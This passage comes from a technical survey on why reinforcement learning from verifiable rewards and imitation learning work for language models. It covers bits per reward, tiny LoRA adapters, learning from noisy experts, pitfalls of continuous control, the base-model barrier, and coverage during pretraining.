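A finer reward can carry more than one bit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score. Even a few may help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a small model that learned to answer questions with a search tool, starting from 9% of answers exactly right. In all three repetitions, rewarding only exact matches gave worse results than rewards with partial credit, even when measured by exact matches. The paper suggests that partial credit may create more differences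 within each group of answers for GRPO to learn from, but it doesn't establish this.

### What the bits are about

Counting bits gives each one equal weight, however useful it is. Most of what a model learns from a page of text concerns wording, names and facts that are irrelevant to a given task, whereas every reward concerns success at the task. Ord concedes this, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that criticises both him and Patel, gives it as the main reason reward training works as well as it does.

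Morris and colleagues describe the mechanism. Suppose a demonstration solves an equation, uses the letter k for the unknown and ends with a cheerful remark. Nothing in it shows which of these matters, so an imitator learns all three. A model that writes many of its own solutions will use various letters and endings, which will appear about equally often in its successes and failures, while correct algebra will appear mostly in the successes. Over many attempts, the effects of the letters and endings cancel out and the effect of the algebra accumulates.

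The blog post offers two observations in support. Reward training can produce large gains within tens of updates, which pretraining never does. Training a model by next-token prediction on its own successful answers produces smaller gains than reward training, even though every token provides a signal. The post cites no measurements for either observation and describes itself as speculative.

A student experiment at Stanford suggests the same thing. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained a small model on mathematics problems with GRPO under several kinds of reward. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52% with one pass-or-fail score per answer, but reached only 43% when every token was scored for agreement with a larger model. However, the larger model may have been a poor one to copy in that setting, because its answers averaged 3,200 tokens and the experiment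 cut answers off at 1,536.

The same blog post accepts part of the argument it criticises. It argues that rewards can move a model a short way in a precise direction but can't supply enough information to learn a language from nothing. According to the post, this is why reward training succeeds only on models that are already strong, and why Patel was right to insist on a reasonable initial pass rate.

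### How few parameters reward training needs

If rewards carry few bits of information, a model should need little space to store what it learns from them. Researchers can test this by limiting how much of the model can change during training.

The usual tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W of a model and adds the product of two thin matrices, W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B. Their shared inner dimension is the *rank*, and a higher rank means more trainable parameters.

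Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could deliver at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information, and it matched the results of training all 8 billion weights. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity. At one bit per episode, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero could deliver at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines Lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training too.

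Morris and colleagues went much further with TinyLoRA, a method that fixes a set of random changes to the weights in advance and trains only the few numbers that determine how to combine them. With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

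The run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 episodes. The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, while the 13 numbers can hold only 208. On this task, then, the amount of information in the rewards did not limit the result.

The result from training 13 parameters may not generalise. The same untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K with a different set-up elsewhere in the paper, so some of the gain from 76% may be due to answer format. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the necessary knowledge and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. On a set of benchmarks that includes harder ones, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, perhaps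 because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the experiments were in mathematics.

Results on image generators suggest that the effect extends beyond mathematics. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained only *steering vectors*, which are fixed vectors added to a network's internal activations regardless of the input. On two rewards, this produced a slightly larger gain than ordinary reward training. Steering vectors could not match what the model learned from supervised training.

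A small update also makes it easier to guarantee that a model will do nearly as well on new problems as on its training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this purpose. The simplest bound of this kind depends on how many policies the update can express. The 13 numbers can express at most 2²⁰⁸ policies, so log|Π| is about 144. With 7,500 training problems, every one of these policies has a true accuracy at most ten percentage points below its training accuracy, with 99% confidence. The same formula applied to all 7.6 billion weights gives a margin far above 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

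It is less clear that small updates suffice *because* rewards carry few bits. Gernitis tested this by comparing adapters of different ranks under sparse and dense rewards. Rank 1 matched full training under every reward, whereas dense rewards should have needed a higher rank if the amount of information determined how large an adapter must be. But the runs were short, with 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the dense rewards may not have carried enough information to fill the smallest adapter.

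Larger adapters can do worse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a LoRA adapter of rank 8 reached 20% accuracy during large-batch training on hard mathematics problems, while adapters of ranks 64 to 256 never exceeded about 6%. A differently structured adapter reached 66%. These were single runs, but a lack of storage cannot explain why the larger adapters failed.

The size of an update also doesn't show how long the learner will take to find it. The route through the binary tree is only 20 bits long but takes about a million attempts to find. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that copying an update is much easier than discovering it. An adapter with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters reproduced the accuracy of the model's reward-trained version on two mathematics benchmarks, after being trained to imitate that version on 100 problems.

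Tan and colleagues demonstrated the opposite case, where a learner needs very little information and rewards still fail to provide it. They put random two-digit codes in the training data as the answers to questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" Each code contains 6.6 bits. With supervised training, the model stored an average of 5.4 of those bits after seeing a code 12 times. With GRPO, it made up to 1,536 attempts at a single code, at most ten of which were correct, and stored no bits by the same measure.

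## When imitation is the harder or the weaker route

Imitation needs few samples in the results above because the expert is easy to copy. She takes the actions she intends, she chooses them from a discrete set, and the policy class Π contains her policy. If one of these conditions fails, the imitator may need exponentially many demonstrations, or it may learn a poor policy however many it gets. Even if all three hold, an imitator that copies the expert perfectly performs no better than she does.

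### Experts who slip

Suppose the local driver knows the right turn at every junction but is easily distracted, so she makes a wrong turn with probability η at each one. (η is the expert's error rate, not the imitator's.) Behaviour cloning can match the way she actually drives with as few demonstrations as before, but that is little use if she rarely reaches her destination. The useful target is the *clean expert*, the driver she would be without the distractions.

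Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, work out what this target costs. In the main version of their problem, the learner knows how often the noise strikes and which actions it produces. It can therefore ask of each candidate policy how probable the recordings would be if that candidate had been distracted in the same way, and choose the candidate that makes them most probable. For a deterministic clean expert and a pass-or-fail reward, coming within ε of her success rate then takes on the order of

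(1 − η)^(−(H+2)) · log|Π|/ε

demonstrations. The paper also proves that no method limited to fixed recordings can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case.

For H = 100, the factor (1 − η)^(−H) is about 2.7 at η = 0.01, about 170 at η = 0.05 and about 5 billion at η = 0.2. So the noise does little harm as long as the expert makes no more than about one slip per episode.

The factor arises when, for example, two candidate policies differ only at the last of 100 junctions on the right route. A recording can be used to distinguish them only if the expert reached that junction, which means she made no wrong turn at the 99 before it. With η = 0.2, this happens about once in 4 billion drives. In the other recordings, she leaves the route earlier and drives through streets where the two candidates agree.

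Interactive imitation avoids this because the expert's slips become wrong labels instead of wrong turns. The learner drives to the last junction itself and asks what to do there, and the answer is right with probability 1 − η however many junctions came before. The algorithm that Sriraman and colleagues propose, NAIL, works as follows:

1. It gives every candidate policy the same weight.
2. It drives one episode with a mixture of the candidates, in proportion to their weights.
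3. It asks the noisy expert for an action in each state on that drive.
4. It raises the weight of the candidates that, once the noise is allowed for, best predict her answers, and returns to step 2.

NAIL needs on the order of H²·log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²) episodes, which is polynomial in the horizon. With 2²⁰ candidates, H = 100, ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, it needs about 22 million episodes at η = 0.2, while learning from fixed recordings would need about a trillion demonstrations. At η = 0.05, however, fixed recordings have the better guarantee, requiring about 26,000 demonstrations compared with NAIL's 15 million episodes.

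NAIL's bound is high partly because it also covers clean experts who act at random. For a deterministic clean expert, a variant called NAILGUN needs only on the order of

log|Π| / (ε(1 − η(1 + q))²)

episodes, where q is the largest probability that the noise gives to any single action. The horizon has disappeared, and the learner no longer has to know the noise, only an upper limit on its rate. With three options at each junction, noise that picks among them evenly and η = 0.2, this comes to about 260 episodes. The result requires η(1 + q) to be below 1, which guarantees that the right turn is the expert's most frequent answer everywhere. Without the assumption of a deterministic expert, the problem may have no solution. If a driver answers "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40%, the learner can't know whether she is a distracted driver who means left or a careful one who varies her route.

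### Two tests with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on small language models. They replaced NAIL's weighting scheme with ordinary gradient training, which makes their method a form of on-policy distillation. The one difference from the standard form is that during training the student writes its most probable token at each step instead of sampling one.

In the first test, the model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down each running sum. The teacher was almost perfect, but the experimenters replaced each of its digits with a random one with 20% probability, and once a sum was wrong, every later digit was random too. Only about 0.3% of complete recordings, roughly 9,000 out of 3 million, were uncorrupted. With this corrupted teacher, behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, while both versions of the new method reached perfect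 accuracy. With a clean teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as the theory for clean experts predicts.

The failure of standard distillation has to do with how the experiment defined noise. The teacher also answered at random whenever the *student's* text contained a wrong sum, so a student that sampled its digits soon got useless answers. Sriraman and colleagues call this type of noise pessimistic. With shorter sums and less noise, behaviour cloning sometimes learned faster from noisy recordings than from clean ones.

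The second test used GSM8K, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The experimenters made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 60% of the problems, and at temperature 4 it wrote gibberish and solved none. The student solved 9% before training. Behaviour cloning on the gibberish reduced this to zero, and standard distillation failed as well. The new method still improved on the untrained student, although the main text reports this for only one of the method's two versions and the appendix reports it for both.

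A student can learn from a teacher that never gets an answer right when sampled at a high temperature, because raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order. The teacher still gives a sensible next token a higher probability than a senseless one. The student can learn from that ranking if its own text is sensible enough for some next tokens to be clearly better than others.

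### Actions on a continuous scale

When actions are continuous, an imitator disagrees with its expert at practically every step. If the expert turns a steering wheel by 12.40 degrees and the imitator turns it by 12.41, that is a disagreement. The horizon-free bound for behaviour cloning is based on the number of episodes that contain a disagreement, so it guarantees nothing here. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the simple example of a learner that sees n exact values of a smooth function. The learner can predict the rest to within about 1/n, but the probability that a prediction is exactly right remains zero.

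The size of the errors therefore matters, and so does whether they grow or fade in the environment. Control theorists call a system *stable* if the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can fail badly even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each system has two state variables, here called the drift and the load. The numbers below are for one setting of the construction.

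- In system A, the drift grows by 40% at each step, but it also changes the load, which pushes the drift back. Left alone, the system is stable.
- In system B, the drift changes sign at each step and shrinks by 10%. This system is stable too.

In both systems, the expert cancels the load's effect on the drift and removes any drift in a single step. To remove the drift, she adds −1.4 times the drift in system A and +0.9 times the drift in system B. But she keeps the drift at zero, so the recordings never show which correction she would make.

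The recordings show the expert cancelling the effect of the load, so an imitator has to do the same. In system A, that removes the only thing keeping the drift in check. Suppose the imitator responds to drift by adding *a* times the drift. Each step then multiplies the drift by 1.4 + *a* in system A and by −0.9 + *a* in system B. These two numbers differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. Even with the best compromise, *a* = −0.25, the drift grows in size by 15% per step in both systems, and after 100 steps an initial error is about a million times larger.

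By the general theorem, the imitator's error in use over H steps is, in the worst case, at least of order 1.05^H times the smallest error that supervised learning could reach on the expert's own data, up to a cap. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If the training error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, the imitator needs about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to offset the factor at 200 steps.

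This holds for any algorithm that learns from fixed recordings, even one that knows the reward, as long as the resulting policy is "simple", meaning that it responds smoothly to the current state alone, with any randomness the same in every state. A learner that knew how the system behaves could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep it stable. If the system may be unstable when left alone, the error can grow as 2^H, again up to a cap, whatever type of policy is used.

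Simchowitz and colleagues also trained imitators on the hard system from their proof. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error when the policies controlled the system rose, and random actions did better than every learned policy. This confirms that the effect occurs in practice when a system has the properties that make this one hard, but it doesn't show that many robots have those properties. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d test, which also has continuous actions, longer episodes barely hurt performance.

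### Three remedies for continuous control

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common robotics practices and finds that they prevent errors from growing exponentially.

With *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, then carries out a whole sequence of actions before observing it again. If the system is stable when left alone, deviations fade during the chunk, and the imitator has fewer chances to react to them wrongly. Suppose each reaction triples a deviation and each step without one reduces it by 10%. The deviation grows if the imitator reacts at every step, but if it reacts once every 20 steps, the deviation shrinks to 3 · 0.9²⁰, or about 36%, of its previous size with each cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the error in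 use is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The policy must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting 20 actions and using only the first gives no protection.

In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only commands a position and a separate fast controller moves the arm there.

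For systems that are unstable on their own, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the action she intended. The recordings then show how she recovers from small deviations, which was missing in the example of systems A and B. This noise can make imitation work because it affects only the execution, unlike the distracted driver's noise, which damaged imitation by corrupting the labels. Some recordings should remain undisturbed, because a learner that sees only disturbed ones may never recover the expert's exact path.

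This gives some of the benefit of interactive imitation without needing an expert available throughout training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method performed about as well as algorithms that query the expert repeatedly. The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from small disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a related result, in which plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread out enough.

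The third remedy is to replace the continuous scale with a finite list of values. If steering angles run from −30 to 30 degrees and the developer divides them into 60 bins, rounding to the middle of a bin changes an angle by at most half a degree. The learner can then use the log loss, as a language model does. However, rounding errors can grow exponentially, and more demonstrations do not reduce them. Cao and Xie show that the effect of these errors grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the rounded policy is smooth, meaning that similar states lead to similar probabilities over the bins. They find that fixed bins are safer in this respect than codes that a neural network learns from the expert's data, because learned codes can change abruptly between neighbouring states even when their average rounding error is small.

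### Experts outside the policy class

If Π does not contain the expert's policy, the imitator can at best find the closest policy in Π. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far a method falls short of that with an *approximation factor* C. With unlimited data, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is at most C times the smallest such distance for any policy in Π.

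For ordinary next-token training with the log loss, C is at least of order H, even when every policy in the class is well behaved. Suppose the best policy in Π has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, so that its success rate is within 0.01 of the expert's. With texts of 1,000 tokens, next-token training may instead choose a policy with a squared distance of about 0.1, whose success rate is only guaranteed to be within about 0.32 of the expert's. With 10,000 tokens, the guarantee no longer rules out any success rate.

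C can be infinite. Suppose a class has two candidates. One copies the expert perfectly except that it gives probability zero to a turn she makes once in a million junctions, and the other turns at random. The first candidate's log loss becomes infinite as soon as the rare turn appears in a recording, so the learner has to choose the random driver. Smoothing the probabilities prevents this failure. Rohatgi and colleagues combine smoothing with a cross-validation step to get a practical method with C of order H, up to logarithmic factors, though the smoothing needs access to the expert's probabilities at each step.

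They also show that no loss that adds up errors token by token can do much better, including the losses used in interactive imitation. A different estimator achieves a constant C but is impractical to compute. For a simplified class of language models, in which fixed features determine the next token, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can get C close to a constant. With a vocabulary of two tokens, however, an algorithm can reduce C to H/K for any fixed K, though it needs more computation as K grows.

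These are worst cases, and interaction may still help in practice when the student is too small to copy its teacher. In the GSM8K test with the clean teacher, every interactive method clearly beat behaviour cloning, and the best raised the student's score from 9% to roughly 40%. Sriraman and colleagues think this was probably a case of misspecification, because the student had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters.

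### Experts who know more than the learner

A learner may also be unable to copy an expert who acts on information the learner lacks. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of human demonstrators, who have more senses than the robots they teach.

Suppose a town has two bridges across a river, and each morning one of them, chosen at random, is shut. A local driver hears on the radio which bridge is open, so he always gets across. The learner has no radio and imitates recordings of his drives, which are identical up to the river, where half go north and half go south. The best possible copy of this behaviour is to choose at random, so the imitator arrives half the time, however many recordings it has. Having an expert in the passenger seat during training does not help, because she names the north bridge on half the days and the south bridge on the other half, and the learner still cannot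 tell which kind of day it is.

Suppose there is also a ferry that gets the driver there in time on 90% of days. The expert never takes it, because she always knows which bridge is open, so it appears in no recording. A reinforcement learner that tries each of the three crossings 20 times would see success rates of about 50% for each bridge and 90% for the ferry. The reward measures what works for a driver without a radio, so after these 60 episodes the learner would very probably choose the ferry. No number of demonstrations could teach it to do so, because they only show what is best for a driver with a radio.

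### The expert's own level

More demonstrations bring the imitator closer to its expert, but also leave it less room to outperform her. Rohatgi and colleagues guarantee that the imitator's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most D below the expert's, where D is the Hellinger distance between their trajectories. The imitator's average score can also be at most D above the expert's. If D is 0.05, an imitator of the driver who arrives 70% of the time can arrive at most 75% of the time.

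An imitator can do better than its expert if it avoids copying her occasional mistakes. A driver who gets each of 20 turns right with probability 0.95 completes only 36% of her drives without a mistake. A learner that has learned her most frequent choice at each junction, and always makes it, completes every drive without a mistake. But it can do no better than the expert would without her occasional mistakes, and it gains nothing if her mistakes are habits. For example, if every driver in town takes the same slow road, the imitator will take it too.

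A reward can separate good habits from bad ones. Suppose the driver takes the main road on half of the drives and arrives on 60% of those, and takes the ring road on the other half and arrives on 80%. A perfect copy splits its drives the same way and arrives 70% of the time. If the copy then trains on rewards, it shifts to the ring road and reaches 80%. If it occasionally tries a back road that works 95% of the time, it can learn to use that too, although no demonstration includes it. Tasks that hardly anyone does well, such as running a national power grid, may have no good demonstrations to copy.

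The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017. It learned Go without any human games, starting from random moves and playing against itself, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human players, and this network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

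AlphaGo Zero had advantages that most tasks lack. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, and an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half, where a pass-or-fail reward carries the most information. The program also used imitation internally. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations to find a better move than its network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to predict the search's choices. The search served as an expert that stayed slightly ahead of the network and improved along with it.

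Evidence from language models is less clear. In experiments by Morris and colleagues (2026), GRPO beat supervised training on worked answers when both could change only a few parameters. The quality of the worked answers did not hold supervised training back, because they were meant to be correct and a model that copied them perfectly would have scored higher than either method did. The model could also solve most of the problems before it received any reward, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not have to start from random behaviour.

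## What a pretrained starting point changes

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because it played an equally strong opponent and so won about half its games. A language model that produced tokens at random would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have too few successes to learn from. Developers therefore train the model to imitate text first, which makes right answers likely enough that some appear, and then use reinforcement learning to make them more frequent. The number of attempts reinforcement learning needs depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly when that stage begins.

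### Attempts before the first success

Let α be the probability that the base model gives the right response to a prompt. If its attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/α attempts on average.

A driver who turns at random through a binary tree of 20 junctions has an α of 1/2²⁰ and needs about a million attempts on average to succeed once. If she studies a few recordings and then picks the right turn with probability 0.8 at each junction on the route, her α rises to 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, and she needs about 87 attempts. She still fails on about 99% of her drives, but studying the recordings has cut the expected number of attempts by a factor of about 12,000.

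The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the route, although after imitation each extra junction multiplies it by 1.25 instead of 2. With 200 junctions, α is 0.8²⁰⁰ and the first success takes about 2×10¹⁹ attempts, which is more than 700 million years at a thousand attempts per second. If the probability of choosing correctly at each junction were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the same route would take only seven or eight attempts.

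Imitation can provide this accuracy when the conditions of the horizon-free bound for behaviour cloning hold. With 2²⁰ candidate policies and a deterministic expert, about 28 demonstrations are enough for a success rate of one half averaged over prompts, however long the task is. But the model may still practically never succeed on some of those prompts.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyze what a base model contributes when a completely correct response receives a reward of 1 and any other response receives 0. They extend linear classification to sequences. The prompt, the text so far and a candidate next token determine a fixed vector of features, and the learner trains only the weights that turn these features into a score, which corresponds to training the last layer of a network. Each prompt has one right response of H tokens. The margin γ now means that,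 under the best weights, the right next token after any correct beginning scores at least γ higher than each of the A − 1 others.

A learner that sees the right responses needs about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples to bring its error rate down to ε, or about 2,000 when γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. Apart from logarithmic factors, a single decision requires the same number, so longer responses need almost no extra examples. This guarantee requires a learning rate that shrinks when the gradient is large. With a constant learning rate, the guarantee is worse by a factor of H.

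For a learner that receives rewards, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu extend their policy gradient method for single decisions, which updates only after a correct response. After a wrong response, the learner makes up to about 1/α further attempts at the same prompt instead of one. Each attempt is equally likely to come from the base model or to consist of uniformly random tokens.

As with the Perceptron, the learner's first response to a prompt is wrong only about 1/γ² times over the whole of training, and each mistake costs up to about 1/α further attempts. It also needs at least one attempt on each of about 1/(γ²ε) prompts. The total is therefore on the order of

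(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries. With α = 0.01 and the same γ and ε as before, this comes to 12,000, six times the number of labelled examples. A learner that can try each prompt only once needs about 1/(αγ²ε) queries, or 200,000.

These figures assume that α is at least 0.01 on every prompt. To allow for variation between prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the *likelihood quantile* Q(ε). They rank the prompts by the probability that the base model answers them correctly and set aside the share ε with the lowest probabilities. Q(ε) is the lowest probability among the rest. A learner that aims for an error rate of ε can fail on the prompts set aside but has to learn the others, so 1/Q(ε) replaces 1/α in the formula.

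For example, suppose a base model has a 1 in 2 chance of answering correctly on 60% of prompts, a 1 in 100 chance on another 30%, and a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance on the last 10%. Its average success rate is about 30%. For a target error of 20%, Q(0.2) is 0.01 and the learner needs about 10,500 reward queries. For a target error of 5%, it has to learn some of the last group, so Q(0.05) is 10⁻¹⁹ and the number of queries rises to about 10²¹. If pretraining has not prepared the model for a prompt at all, the right response is only as likely as under random typing, 1/A^H, and the number of queries is exponential in H.

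Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that pretraining a little longer does not always give the hardest prompts a reasonable α. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining method can leave Q(ε) as low as 1/A^H. With many more, supervised training alone reaches an error of ε, so training on rewards adds little. In the running example, 2,000 labelled examples bring the error to about 5%. Getting to 1% takes about 10,000 labelled examples, or possibly an exponential number of reward queries.

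This happens, for example, when there are many rare kinds of prompt, each requiring knowledge that the others don't provide. A model that has seen no example of one kind has to guess every token of its answer, and pretraining on other kinds doesn't make its guesses any better. Real prompts usually have more in common, and many have more than one acceptable response, so the theorem describes the worst case.

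Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu demonstrated the barrier on an artificial task with 32 groups of prompts, 32 possible tokens and responses of 128 tokens. After pretraining, the right response had a probability below 10⁻¹² in four of the groups. Policy gradient with outcome rewards made no progress on those four after about four million attempts, or 128,000 per group, because even one success was extremely unlikely. Rewarding each correct token raised the probability of the right response in these groups.

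They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, making 64 attempts at each. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but on the hardest problems both models had a quantile of zero. However, 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a trillion, and that difference determines whether further training is feasible.

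### How next-token prediction produces coverage

Pretraining doesn't aim at a high probability of success on later tasks. It minimises the log loss on text, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why this should leave a model from which reward training can start. They measure coverage with a *coverage profile*. If π_D is the source of the training text and π̂ is the trained model, then

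Cov_N = probability that π_D(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where the response y comes from π_D. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times rarer than the source does. If people give a certain proof 1% of the time and the model gives it once in 100,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000. The proof is then uncovered for N = 100 but covered for N = 10,000.

The profile determines how well *best-of-N* sampling works. In this method, the model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-N is of the same order as Cov_N, measured against a policy that solves the task. Theorists know less about how reward training depends on Cov_N.

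The log loss of a complete response appears to be a poor guide to coverage. The excess loss over the true source can grow in proportion to H, even for a model with a single parameter. The standard conversion from loss to coverage then implies that N must be about e^(excess loss/ε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 22,000 attempts for an excess loss of 1 and e¹⁰⁰ attempts for an excess loss of 10.

This conversion is often far too pessimistic, because a few responses can dominate the loss. Suppose one text in a thousand has an unusual ending, and a model trains on 500 texts. There is a 61% chance that none has this ending. If none does, the best fit to the data gives the ending a probability of zero. The average loss is then infinite, but the model still covers 99.9% of texts.

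Chen and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a finite policy class Π contains the source of the text, Cov_N after training on n texts is at most of order log|Π|/n with high probability, and part of the bound shrinks further as N grows. The bound can depend on H only through log|Π|, as in behaviour cloning. The proof uses the fact that a model that gives a training text at most 1/N of its true probability has a log loss on that text at least log N higher than the true source has. If this happened on many texts, another model in the class would fit the data better, and training would select that model instead.

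The theorem assumes that training finds the best fit. Plain stochastic gradient descent with one pass over the data and a constant learning rate can bring back the factor of H, because some prompts produce gradients that grow with the length of the response. Dividing each update by the size of its gradient removes the factor, as does a shrinking learning rate in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis.

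In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the excess loss at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile did not. Within one run, the loss kept falling even when coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best for best-of-N sampling.

Chen and colleagues measure coverage relative to the training text, so the text has to contain good responses. If one text in ten contains a solution to a certain kind of problem, a model that covers the text also covers the solution, with a loss of about a factor of ten. If no text contains one, the theorem gives no guarantee. Even with suitable text, about log|Π|/n of the responses may remain uncovered, and reward training stalls on those at the base-model barrier.

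### Coverage and the cost of computation

Even when α is low, a learner may not need many reward queries. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the rewards a learner requests separately from the responses it generates. The distinction matters when a person or a slow proof checker supplies the rewards.

The base model's *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability for a response to the base model's probability for it. If the target policy always gives a response that the base model gives once in 1,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 1,000. The target policy maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model, so the coefficient is at most e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000.

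In their setting, differences in expected reward are linear in d features of a response. A low score therefore gives information about other responses with similar features, whereas in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting a wrong response earns 0 however close it was. An earlier algorithm, XPO, uses this linear structure and needs only about d²/ε² reward queries, however poor the coverage is. But nobody has shown that it can run in a reasonable time.

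Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra computation that poor coverage requires. In their hard example, one hidden response earns the reward and the base model rarely gives it. The learner can search for the right weights, which takes a number of samples exponential in d, or it can keep drawing from the base model until the response appears. Unless the learner requests rewards for a substantial share of all possible responses, the number of responses it generates must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up to the limits set by d and β.

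Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, roughly matches this limit and uses few rewards. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but gets scores for a pair only if the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of such differences is limited in d dimensions, so drawing more pairs eventually stops adding scores. The algorithm then fits a reward model to the scores and uses it to select among further responses from the base model. This selection continues after training, and each answer from the finished policy requires a number of draws about equal to the coverage coefficient.

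### Priming a model for or against the answer

These theorems concern simplified models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage in real language models by changing how likely the models were to give the right answer before reward training began.

In the simplest task, the model had to produce a particular film quotation and earned a reward only if its output contained the exact words. Each model had three versions. One was first trained on a mixture of quotations in which the target made up 20% of the samples, one was left unmodified, and one was trained to make the target quotation as unlikely as possible. The table shows how often each version produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before and after reward training.

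| Model | Primed for the quotation | Unmodified | Trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Every model that began at 3.5% or more learned the quotation almost perfectly, and no model that began at zero learned anything. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 updates and then caught up with its primed version.

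Algorithms such as GRPO have particular difficulty when success rates are low, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If every answer in a group fails, each reward equals the group's average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. With groups of eight, about one group in four includes a success when the success rate is 3.5%, and about one in forty does when the rate is 0.31%.

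Qwen2-1.5B failed to learn the quotation, but a success rate of 0.31% is still about one success in 320 attempts, so a longer run or larger groups might have been enough. The results for models that began at zero are closer to the theoretical barrier.

Clay and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The primed version rose from 26.6% to 85.9%, the unmodified version rose from 3.9% to 10.2%, and the version trained against the answer stayed at zero. The unmodified version started slightly higher than Qwen2-7B, which learned the quotation almost perfectly from 3.5%. The initial success rate therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

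### The dispute over sharpening

If reward training reinforces only successes that the model already produces, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers call this *sharpening* and test for it with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

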